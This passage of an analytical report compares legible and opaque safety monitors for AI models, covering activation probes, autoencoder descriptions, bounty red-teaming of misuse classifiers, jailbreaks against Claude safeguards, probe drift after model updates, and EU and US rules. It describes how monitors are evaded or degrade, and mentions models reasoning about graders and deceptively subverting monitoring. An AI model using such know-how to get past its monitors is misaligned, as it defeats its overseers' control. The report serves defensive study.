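| System prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The monitors trained on the original computations did best on every model, but beat the strongest altered version by at most 0.014. They had a similarly small advantage at predicting, before the model had seen a hint, whether the hint would change its answer.

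All the monitors did worse in cases where paraphrasing the question changed how the model behaved, but those trained on the original computations still did better than the others, often by a wider gap. The answer margin is about as legible as a monitor can be, since it is a single number with a plain meaning. It nearly matched the opaque monitors overall but was much less reliable in these cases, where its AUROC was as much as 0.275 lower than in the rest.

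Oldfield and colleagues show that a model can recreate most of the useful signal by rereading the conversation. This doesn't establish that a separate model monitoring only the text could find the signal, because the altered conversations all went through the same model and the trained monitors all read its activations. When the researchers asked the models whether the hint had mattered, without any training, the AUROC was only 0.64 to 0.80. Their test also used two-option questions with written reasoning switched off, conditions very different from a long session with an agent.

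Still, if a separate reader can find most of the signal, a text monitor is a serious alternative to an activation monitor. It costs much more to run, but it can quote the sentence that triggered its alarm, and anyone can check the quotation. The best evidence on separate readers comes from tests of verbalisers, because the obvious way to test a description of activations is to compare it with what a model can learn from the text alone.

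### Asking another model to read the activations

A verbaliser lets an investigator keep an opaque monitor and get a description of the activations in words when it fires. One kind, the activation oracle, takes activations as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it on a model trained to make users guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified both the game and the word, "tree", from the model's activations.

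However, an oracle could often answer correctly without learning anything special about the model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier method of the same kind on questions from previous evaluations, such as which currency a country uses. On Llama 3.1 8B, the verbaliser answered 64% correctly on average. The same model got 64% when it read the original text instead of the activations. On Ministral, another small model, the text-only version did better, at 68% against 61%.

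Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. An ordinary language model that read only the reconstructions did about as well as the verbaliser on most of the questions. A verbaliser might therefore work by recovering the text and then answering from it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this possibility as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

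Li and colleagues also found that when a verbaliser had learned facts that the monitored model hadn't, its answers tended to draw on those facts. This could badly mislead an investigator checking whether a model has learned how to make a toxin, because the answer might reflect only what the verbaliser has learned.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced, don't need questions with known answers for training. They work like a sparse autoencoder, but with a short text in place of the list of features:

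1. A verbaliser turns an activation vector h into a text z.
2. A second model, the reconstructor, reads only z and produces a vector ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both models to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².

Both start as copies of the monitored model and are first trained on summaries of ordinary text. Once fully trained, they recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, so the text leaves out a good deal.

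This procedure doesn't require z to be true. A verbaliser could score well by repeating the text that produced the activation, which would give an investigator nothing new. In practice, the descriptions often get the theme right but the details wrong. For example, the description for a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the passage never mentions. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that such errors don't become rarer with more training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, because these claims are more likely to be true.

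Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on tasks closer to an investigator's work. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen3-8B was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, so the descriptions revealed information that the model had encoded but couldn't report. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate with only the text than Qwen3-8B was with either. So an investigator with access to a strong model may learn more by showing it the conversation than by using descriptions of the weaker model's activations.

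Another test measured how well the descriptions showed whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They improved early in training, but neither more training nor a better design improved them further. Scores on tests of intermediate steps in mathematics and of a book's period fell with long training, even as the reconstructions improved. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the descriptions may drop details useful to an auditor in favor of details that help rebuild the vector.

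Having a language model reward true statements and penalise false ones reduced false claims when it was done briefly at the end of training. When it was done throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, which is a way to avoid being wrong.

### Finding a fault

The strongest argument for reading activations is that it can reveal problems nobody was looking for. Bazzani and Mossing report that Anthropic's researchers used autoencoder descriptions to find cases where Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to be reasoning about a grader. Neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading, so a text monitor would have had little evidence to use. Researchers can check only indirectly what the model was thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that mentions of being tested were more common in descriptions from evaluations than in those from real use, and became less common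 when the researchers made an evaluation more realistic.

Descriptions also helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to people writing in English. They suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The researchers might also have found this data without the descriptions, by searching for replies in the wrong language.

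In controlled tests, tools that read activations help find faults that researchers planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to work out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved, and agents with autoencoder descriptions succeeded more often than agents without them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports a similar advantage for agents with access to activation information over agents that could only talk to the model. But training a model on one narrow subject leaves unusually clear traces, so faults that arise naturally may be harder to read.

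All these faults were in the monitored model. The best evidence that named features help find faults in a monitor or its data is still that they exposed punctuation and mislabelled sentences in training sets, but ordinary probes exposed several of the same faults. Researchers found the deception probes' false alarms by reading and writing examples. No study appears to have given one group a legible monitor and another group an opaque monitor along with its errors, then counted the faults each group found.

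### Explaining a fault

An explanation of why something happened should help predict what would happen if the circumstances changed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Would this change your answer?* to test three tools that read activations, starting with odd behaviour in real conversations. For instance, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code that produces random numbers from 2 to 11, saying the range was 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The input names "max" and "min" had misled it. When an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

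The team collected many such experiments and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict, from the original conversation, whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Opus could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or the named features of a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools improved its predictions. The result was the same when two other companies' models made the predictions, and after an AI agent had spent a night trying to improve how Opus used the tools.

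The tools influenced Opus's predictions but misled it about as often as they helped. Their output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, without connecting the two. For edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly identified the cause in only 0.6% of cases. An investigator who reads that a model was "thinking about" parameter names and number ranges still has to guess whether one caused the error in the other.

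Karvonen and colleagues didn't test explanations of a monitor's alarms. A rule such as GAVEL's phishing formula states exactly which combination of elements triggers an alarm, which is an advantage over a list of active features, but it doesn't explain why the opaque detector underneath found those elements. For everything else, editing the input works well on any monitor. An investigation of this kind takes five to 15 experiments and costs about $1 to $2. It should cost even less for a probe. The team had to sample 30 replies for each edit because a model's replies vary, whereas a probe always gives the same text the same score.

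Experiments on examples have explained individual failures at least as convincingly as anything read from activations, and nobody seems to have shown that a legible monitor explains them better.

### Repairing a fault

The clearest repair in these studies was made without reading a monitor. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that a probe mistook exam-style formatting for a test. A new probe was trained on paired examples, so that tests and ordinary requests both appeared in both formats. The share of reformatted user prompts classified as tests fell from 94.5% to 7.2%, and the new probe still recognised every test written in a casual style. The repair depended on knowing the fault, which had been found by rewriting prompts.

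The same approach could help a deception probe that fires on sarcasm and recited lines. A developer would add honest sarcasm and honest acting to the training data, alongside real lies in the same styles. McKenzie and colleagues' stakes probe improved noticeably with only 32 examples from its new setting. For strategic deception, however, someone first has to find examples that everyone agrees are lies.

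Natarajan and colleagues' specific instructions allow a more readable kind of repair. If a probe misses models that hide what they can do, a developer can train another on instructions about concealment that a policy specialist can read. On artificial examples of each kind of deception, the probe named for that kind beat the one trained on Apollo's instructions in 12 of 16 cases, but it was among the three best probes in only eight. A probe's name therefore helps a developer choose which one to try, but does not replace testing it.

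Editable rules are the most likely to have an advantage at this stage. If GAVEL's phishing rule flags charity newsletters, a developer can add a condition about deception and know exactly which conversations the new rule will treat differently, assuming the detector recognises the condition. Retraining a probe on newsletters may also change how it classifies unrelated messages, and the developer will find out only by rerunning the old tests. Editing the rule would save time and prevent some surprises, but it wouldn't guarantee fewer errors.

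A fair test, which nobody appears to have run, would give two teams the same hundred false alarms and have one edit a rule and the other retrain a probe. The researchers would then record how long each team took and how many false alarms and misses its monitor produced on new cases. They would need to count misses because an exception for actors rehearsing their lines could also let through harmful requests presented as rehearsals.

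## Which monitors hold up under attack and model updates

Most of the evidence so far comes from fixed test sets. After deployment, people repeatedly try to get harmful requests past a monitor, and developers keep changing the model whose activations it reads. Either can cause a monitor that did well in testing to fail.

Predictions differ about which monitors will survive attack. Simple monitors may have fewer hidden weaknesses, because they have fewer parts that can fail on a strange input. Complex monitors may instead do better, because they can draw a finer boundary. A weighted sum can only split activation space with a flat surface, so some attacks will land on the harmless side, whereas a complex monitor can curve its boundary to catch them. If a monitor uses written rules, publishing them shows attackers what to avoid. People can optimise both models and inputs to escape activation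 monitors, so the practical question is how much effort an attack takes.

### A linear probe against 7,000 attempts

Anthropic has published the most thorough tests. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. During training, they averaged its raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't cause a whole exchange to be flagged. In use, the probe keeps a moving average instead, which requires storing only one number.

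They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers had tried to extract dangerous information. None of the classifiers had been trained on exchanges from these red-teamers. An attack counted as successful if the reply was harmful and the monitor never flagged it. The team set each monitor's threshold to flag 0.1% of the ordinary chatbot conversations in the WildChat dataset.

About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe. This rate was lower than for a small text classifier and slightly higher than for one about three times as large, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, a problem that doesn't show up when the threshold is based on ordinary conversations.

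The probe therefore lost little accuracy by using a linear boundary. But it let more attacks through when it read fewer layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that smaller monitors are safer. The result doesn't support legible monitors either, because a linear probe on every layer has far too many unnamed inputs for anyone to interpret. The 7,000 exchanges were also a fixed collection, so nobody was adapting attacks to this probe's responses.

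### Monitors that miss different attacks

The probe was most useful when combined with a text classifier. When Cunningham and colleagues averaged its raw score with the Haiku classifier's, far fewer attacks succeeded than against either alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly.

This is probably because the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes, so fewer attacks get past both. When the team compared how the monitors ranked the jailbreak attempts, the probe's ranking matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than the two text classifiers' rankings matched each other, although all three were trained on similar data. The team chose the weights for each average using the test set, which inflates the results slightly, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

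*Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 workshop paper, reported a similar difference, with uncorrelated errors between probes and text classifiers. The probes also held up better under adversarial pressure.

Anthropic has since added a different kind of monitor, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the safety of the conversation. It names the type of harm, gives a priority for human review and explains its assessment in one sentence. On Claude Fable 5, with false positives held to 1%, this method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

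Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which may be wrong. A better reason to add self-assessment is that, since June, it has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified. Its one-sentence explanation makes its verdicts easier to check than a probe's score. However, as with any language-model reviewer, the explanation may leave out what influenced the verdict.

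### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

For the production system, Cunningham and colleagues put a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in front of a classifier made from Haiku 4.5. For each exchange that the probe refers, the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe scores an exchange −1 and the classifier scores it 3, the final score is 0.8. If the threshold were 0, the system would flag the exchange even though the probe alone would not.

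The team ran the system on real traffic for a month starting in December 2025. The probe referred about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or about one in 110 of those referred.

Anthropic also paid red-teamers to attack this system and three earlier ones, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. The red-teamers had to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. A strategy counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it worked on at least six of the eight questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as one from an unguarded model.

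The first system judged prompts and replies separately. The second, an "exchange classifier", judged each reply together with its prompt. The third was a cascade of two such text classifiers, and the fourth was the production system with the probe.

| System | Model guarded | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
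| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of text classifiers | Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and text classifier | Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The production system had the lowest rate and needed only 3.5% as much computation as the earliest one. But its rate depends on a single vulnerability. If it were exactly as weak as the cascade of text classifiers, red-teamers would have found an average of m = 1.74 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. The probability of finding at most one would then be

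e^−m × (1 + m) = 0.48

So a system no better than the cascade would do this well about half the time, and even one as weak as the earliest system would do so about 12% of the time. These calculations treat every attempt as independent, but one person may spend thousands of attempts refining one idea, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The amount of red-teaming also differed among the last three systems, and the guarded models changed, although Cunningham and colleagues think the change of models matters little because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, offered larger rewards for strategies that worked on every question, and gave participants sample questions with marking guides. Those changes probably helped the attackers, in which case the table understates the improvement. But the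 production system flagged more real traffic than the two systems before it, so part of its apparent strength may come from a stricter setting.

No red-teamer found a strategy that worked on all eight questions against the production system. Nobody in the bounty programme had found one against the cascade of text classifiers either, but experts outside the programme later did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

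The largest drop in the table came when the text classifier began to read prompts and replies together, before Anthropic added any probe. The 7,000 fixed exchanges are therefore stronger evidence for combining a probe with a text classifier than the red-teaming is. The red-teaming mainly shows that the combination stayed strong while using much less compute.

None of the four systems contained a legible monitor, so the results can't show whether one would have been weaker. The closest evidence is the Google DeepMind test in which probes on named features did worse than an ordinary linear probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks. A legible monitor might still be worth adding to a combination if it caught attacks the others missed. A developer could test this by adding one, resetting the threshold to keep the same false positive rate, and counting how many attacks still succeeded.

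During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around the classifiers could let attacks through no matter how good the classifiers were. Testing the complete system might reveal such a bug, but reading a monitor's rules wouldn't.

### Newer safeguards against cyberattacks

Anthropic now uses the same two-stage design to stop its models from helping with cyberattacks. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June, reports several tests of these safeguards, and the results varied widely.

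An outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on Fable 5, and the model complied with none of the single harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute tested the same launch version and, within hours, developed a jailbreak that got the model to answer such requests. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. The perfect score against known jailbreaks was therefore a poor guide to how well the safeguards would work against experts who could adapt their attacks.

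In a public bounty programme, participants made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks most or all cyber tasks, and only two that worked on particular tasks. But they couldn't automate their attacks through Anthropic's API, and the target was Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5.

Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short cyber tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards. The company doesn't regard the 5% as a serious weakness because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. It expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, a much lower standard than being unbreakable.

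Within weeks of the launch, Anthropic had to respond to a jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on 1 July that a new classifier blocked this technique in over 99% of cases. This is good evidence that the classifier works against the known technique, but it provides little evidence about how well it would work against new ones.

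Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, the highest level on Anthropic's scale. Such a jailbreak would be easy to find, easy to turn into an attack, and effective across many tasks on a model that gives attackers a large advantage. The company says it hasn't found one for Fable 5 either, so it apparently didn't rate the technique behind the export controls as critical.

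These tests measure each safeguard system as a whole, so they don't show how many attacks the probe and the text classifier each caught, or how a more legible monitor would have done in place of either.

### What a published rule gives away

An attacker who can read a monitor's rule can plan a request that falls outside it before making any attempts. Without the rule, the attacker has to experiment, and each failed attempt gives the operator a chance to notice. Keeping the rule secret can therefore delay a successful attack, but it doesn't give permanent protection.

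A rule reveals less that an attacker can use when it describes the harm itself rather than only signs of it. After restoring access to Fable 5, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block. The list prohibits ransomware, for example, but treats analysing logs and fixing known flaws as benign. An attacker gains almost nothing by learning that ransomware is on the list, since the only way to comply is to stop asking for it. Rudin's reply to worries about gaming, that obeying a well-designed rule should remove the problem, holds in this case.

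It works less well for a rule like GAVEL's phishing formula, whose conditions are common signs of a scam. A scammer who knows the signs can try to avoid them and still deceive people.

Anthropic's list also describes what the company wants its classifiers to do, which isn't exactly what they do. By design, the classifiers block some harmless requests as a "safety margin", and Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A security analyst whose request to examine a log is blocked can cite the list to argue that the block was a mistake. The list doesn't show attackers how the classifiers recognise anything.

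Written rules can also guide an opaque monitor through its training. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier, then spent several weeks rewriting its "constitution", the rules for what it should block and allow. The changes added detailed exemptions for benign uses, and experts inside and outside the company commented on them. They could criticise the policy in plain language even though nobody could interpret the classifier that learned from it.

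Openness may also help defenders. Anthropic notes that security researchers have long favoured responsible disclosure of software flaws because defenders gain more from the reports than attackers do. Anthropic also invites outsiders to submit jailbreaks for Fable 5. Cryptographers go further and publish the full design of their ciphers, which stay safe because users keep a short key secret. Users can replace a leaked key, but a monitor whose exact rule has leaked needs a new rule.

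The release of Anthropic's list can't show how much publication helps attackers, because the company was changing its classifiers during the same period. A bounty programme could measure this by showing a monitor's rules to a random half of its red-teamers and comparing how long each half took to succeed.

### When the model changes

Updating the model can break a probe even without an attack. The probe's weights are fitted to particular activation values, and further training of the model can change what those values represent.

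*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested this on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Duan trained linear probes on the original models and ran them unchanged on updated versions. The four tasks were detecting harmful prompts, detecting high-stakes situations, detecting personal data, and telling unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Six layers, five training runs per probe and up to 12 updates per model gave 2,520 comparisons.

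Some of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Others used LoRA, a lightweight form of further training that adds a small set of new weights. Duan trained LoRA versions for general instructions, safer behaviour and removing personal data, and tested each with the new weights kept separate and with them merged into the model. The last kind of update, QLoRA, applies LoRA to a quantized model.

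| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes left below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Quantization did little damage, but further training often did a lot. The damage also varied by task. Across all updates, 57% of personal-data probes lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% of harmfulness probes, 21% of high-stakes probes and 8% of probes that distinguished unsafe requests from similar safe ones.

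Small changes in AUROC could hide larger losses at a strict threshold. The high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 in AUROC, but the share of high-stakes cases they caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 11.7 percentage points. (Duan built that test from artificial templates, so the exact figure may not apply to real conversations.)

Before testing the updated model, Duan could partly predict which probes would get worse from information such as the type of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. For types of update missing from the predictor's training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual declines was 0.72, against 0.58 for the best simple average. For a model missing from that data, the predictor was barely better than the simple average, at 0.67 against 0.64. Duan recommends using it to decide which probes to recheck first, not as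 a substitute for rechecking.

Most of the damage was repairable, because the information had moved rather than disappeared. Suppose a probe's weights are (1, 0) and a harmful prompt used to produce the activations (2, 0), for a score of 2. If an update changes those activations to (0, 2), the score falls to 0. A matrix A that turns (0, 2) back into (2, 0) restores the score without changing the probe:

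score = w·(Ax′) + b

Here x′ is the activation vector from the updated model. Developers can find A by running the same unlabeled prompts through both versions of the model.

In 216 comparisons, 111 probes needed repair, and this method repaired all of them by Duan's standard. The standard was lenient, since a probe that fell from an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.65 and recovered to 0.71 would have passed. But the actual recoveries were much better. The harmfulness probes, for instance, returned to about 0.95, their original level. Training new probes on the updated models also recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

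### A 1% threshold that became 15%

A probe can pass Duan's checks and still fail in use. If a model update raises every score by the same amount, the false positive rate at a fixed threshold rises, but AUROC doesn't change, because it depends only on whether harmful cases score above harmless ones.

As a made-up example, suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of these prompts. If an update adds 1 to the scores of both harmful and harmless prompts, the AUROC stays the same, but the threshold now flags about 9% of the harmless ones.

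Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found that updates to publicly released models can change a probe's false positive rate. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept both probe and threshold fixed through 16 model updates. In the first phase, the false positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine tests. In the second, it at least doubled in two of nine and fell by at least half in one. The phases used different kinds of updates and prompt formats, so the results don't show which difference made the second phase milder.

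In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Over a million harmless exchanges, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000. Yet no probe's AUROC changed by more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 tests, and Duan's criteria identified no failures.

A falling false positive rate may be more dangerous than a rising one, because users complain when a monitor starts blocking ordinary questions but not when it becomes too permissive. Safety-oriented training also shifted the rates more than the same amount of general training did, so an update meant to make a model safer may be especially likely to disrupt its monitor.

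A developer can easily restore the false positive rate by running a saved set of harmless prompts through the updated model and moving the threshold until the probe flags 1% of them again. In the first phase, this brought the average false positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Duan's kind of repair, which maps the new activations onto the old ones, was less reliable for this purpose. Shire and Kim tried two versions of it. One left the false positive rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests, and the other did so in 13.

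Resetting the threshold controls only false alarms. A developer also needs labelled harmful prompts to learn whether the updated monitor still catches attacks. Developers can do all of these checks and repairs without understanding the probe.

### Whether names and rules carry over

Duan and Shire and Kim tested only linear probes, so their results don't directly show how monitors with named features or written rules would fare. But the way these monitors work gives little reason to expect them to be immune.

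A feature in a sparse autoencoder, much like a linear probe, is a direction in the activations of one particular model, so it can also go stale if an update moves the information elsewhere. Duan also cites earlier work suggesting that quantization can damage these features while the model predicts text about as well as before, although it did little harm to the probes.

An outdated feature name could be worse than no name. After a model update, a reviewer might still see "nerve agents" beside an alarm even though the feature now responds to chemistry in general. The developer would have to retest each name as well as the monitor's error rates.

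Written rules carry over more easily because "making a threat" means the same thing whichever model is being monitored, but the detectors that apply the rules don't have this advantage. The earlier rule that joins three elements with "or" wrongly flags about 5.9% of harmless conversations. If an update raised the false alarm rate for each element from 2% to 6%, the same rule with the same wording would wrongly flag 1 − 0.94³, or about 17%.

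Plain-language policies and labelled examples are the easiest parts of a monitoring system to reuse with a new model. For its public bounty programme, Anthropic kept the text classifier it had built for Fable 5 and trained a new probe on Opus 4.8 with the same data. The self-assessment instruction is also in plain English, so Anthropic can give it to a new model unchanged, but would still have to measure how well the model follows it.

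Separate detectors may be easier to repair than a single probe for all misuse. After a model update, a developer could test each of GAVEL's 23 elements on its own examples and retrain only those that had drifted. The same tests could show which kinds of request a single probe now missed, but retraining it to catch them might change its scores on everything else.

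## What laws and auditors require of a safety monitor

As of December 2026, none of the main European and American rules on AI requires a developer to use a monitor that people can read. Several require developers to test their safeguards and keep records, and the operator of an opaque probe can do both. The strictest requirements to give reasons apply to decisions such as suspending someone's account, and the company that made the decision must meet them whatever software it used.

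It matters whether a rule covers the monitor itself, the model it watches or the decision about a user. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires systems to produce output that people can interpret, but only for a list of "high-risk" uses that doesn't include screening chatbot users for misuse.

### Rules for the monitor itself

Article 13 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to come with instructions that state how accurate it is. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life and resistance to inputs designed to fool it.

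A well-documented opaque probe could probably meet most of these requirements, but it is unclear what counts as interpreting its output. Interpreting a score of 0.97 could mean knowing how often the monitor is wrong about cases that score that high, which a developer can measure, or knowing what in the conversation produced the score. The wording fits the first reading better, because Article 13 requires information that helps explain an output only "where applicable".

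The high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing. A monitor could still fall under these articles as part of a listed system, for example if a probe could overrule software that ranks job applicants. The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July, postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

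American bank regulators have much longer experience with models that are hard to read. Their main guidance for 15 years was a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced in April with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but it covers other AI models. If a bank monitors an AI agent, the guidance therefore doesn't cover the agent or a language model that reviews the agent's transcripts. A probe that only outputs a score isn't generative, so the guidance could cover it if its errors could cost the bank money. The monitor that Tatsat and Shater built at Barclays, where a mistaken tool call could place a trade, might qualify.

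The guidance describes three ways to validate a model:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Validators examine the design, the assumptions and the choice of data.
- **Outcomes analysis.** They compare the model's outputs with what later happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** They check whether the model still performs as expected when customers, products or markets change.

Only the first of these has much to do with legibility, and the guidance on it is flexible. It says that examining a model's theoretical construction suits some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. A bank could therefore validate an opaque probe by comparing it with a readable one, much as Rudin's weaker policy would require.

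The guidance also warns about risks that models share because they rely on the same data or assumptions, as a probe and a text classifier do when both are trained on the same synthetic attacks. It calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to get changes made.

Banking guidance is of limited use to a monitor's operator for two reasons. Outcomes analysis works for loans because a bank eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, but an AI company may never learn that an exchange its monitor cleared helped someone build a weapon. The guidance is also unenforceable. The Federal Reserve and its partners say they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management.

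### Rules for the model being monitored

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Providers must evaluate these models (including with adversarial tests), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The article doesn't mention monitors, but a monitor is one of the main ways to reduce the risk of misuse, so its performance becomes part of the provider's case that the model is safe enough.

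A voluntary code gives the details. According to the European Commission, the code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few providers covered by Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

The chapter lists monitoring and filtering of a model's inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard. Under it, safeguards should withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking, and developers should report to the EU's AI Office which safeguards they use and where those fall short. In the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories also recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. Continuous assessment matters because a model update can change how well a probe works. The false alarm rate of Shire and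 Kim's probe rose from 1% to 15% after an update. A developer that tested a probe once and then updated the model would have trouble showing that it had assessed the probe continuously.

Nothing in this favours legible monitors, and one principle may count against them. Signatories accept that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If a developer chose a legible monitor that missed 6% of known attacks over an opaque one that missed 2%, it would have to explain why the worse detector was appropriate. Legibility might be a good enough reason if reading the monitor had exposed failures that tests had missed, but the developer would need evidence of that.

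The US Congress hasn't passed a comparable law, so the most specific duties come from states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, apply safeguards, and use third parties to test those safeguards. They may redact trade secrets and details that would weaken security if published, so the public version doesn't have to include a monitor's threshold or training data.

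SB 53 deals with monitoring directly in one place, its rule on incident reporting. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

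To apply that definition, a developer has to decide whether a model was being deceptive or only appeared to be. Deception probes raise false alarms, so a high score from one isn't enough to determine whether the developer must file a report, and a legible monitor's verdict wouldn't be enough on its own either.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a similar published framework and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Neither state's law gives users a right to learn why a monitor flagged a conversation.

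### One suspended account

Europe does have such rights, though they may not all apply to chatbots. Suppose a toxicologist in Vienna pays for a chatbot subscription and asks how a nerve agent breaks down in the body, in order to treat someone exposed to it. A probe scores the conversation 0.97, and the company mistakenly suspends the account for breaking its weapons policy.

Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, a hosting service that suspends an account because of something the user provided must give that user a "clear and specific statement of reasons", according to the text published by the Council of the EU. The statement is due by the day the suspension begins. The table shows how much of the statement the company could fill in, depending on whether the probe acted alone.

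| What the statement must contain | Probe acting alone | Probe followed by a review |
|---|---|---|
| The type of restriction and, where relevant, its duration | Yes | Yes |
| Whether software detected the content or took the decision | Yes | Yes |
| The facts and circumstances relied on | Only that a classifier flagged the conversation | Yes, by citing the message |
| The contract term involved and why the content breaks it | The term, but not the reason | Yes |
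| How to challenge the decision | Yes | Yes |

The company can complete most of the statement without knowing how the probe works. But the statement must also explain why the question breaks the weapons policy. The probe's score of 0.97 doesn't explain this, and a list of its weights wouldn't either. A person or another system has to read the conversation and compare it with the policy.

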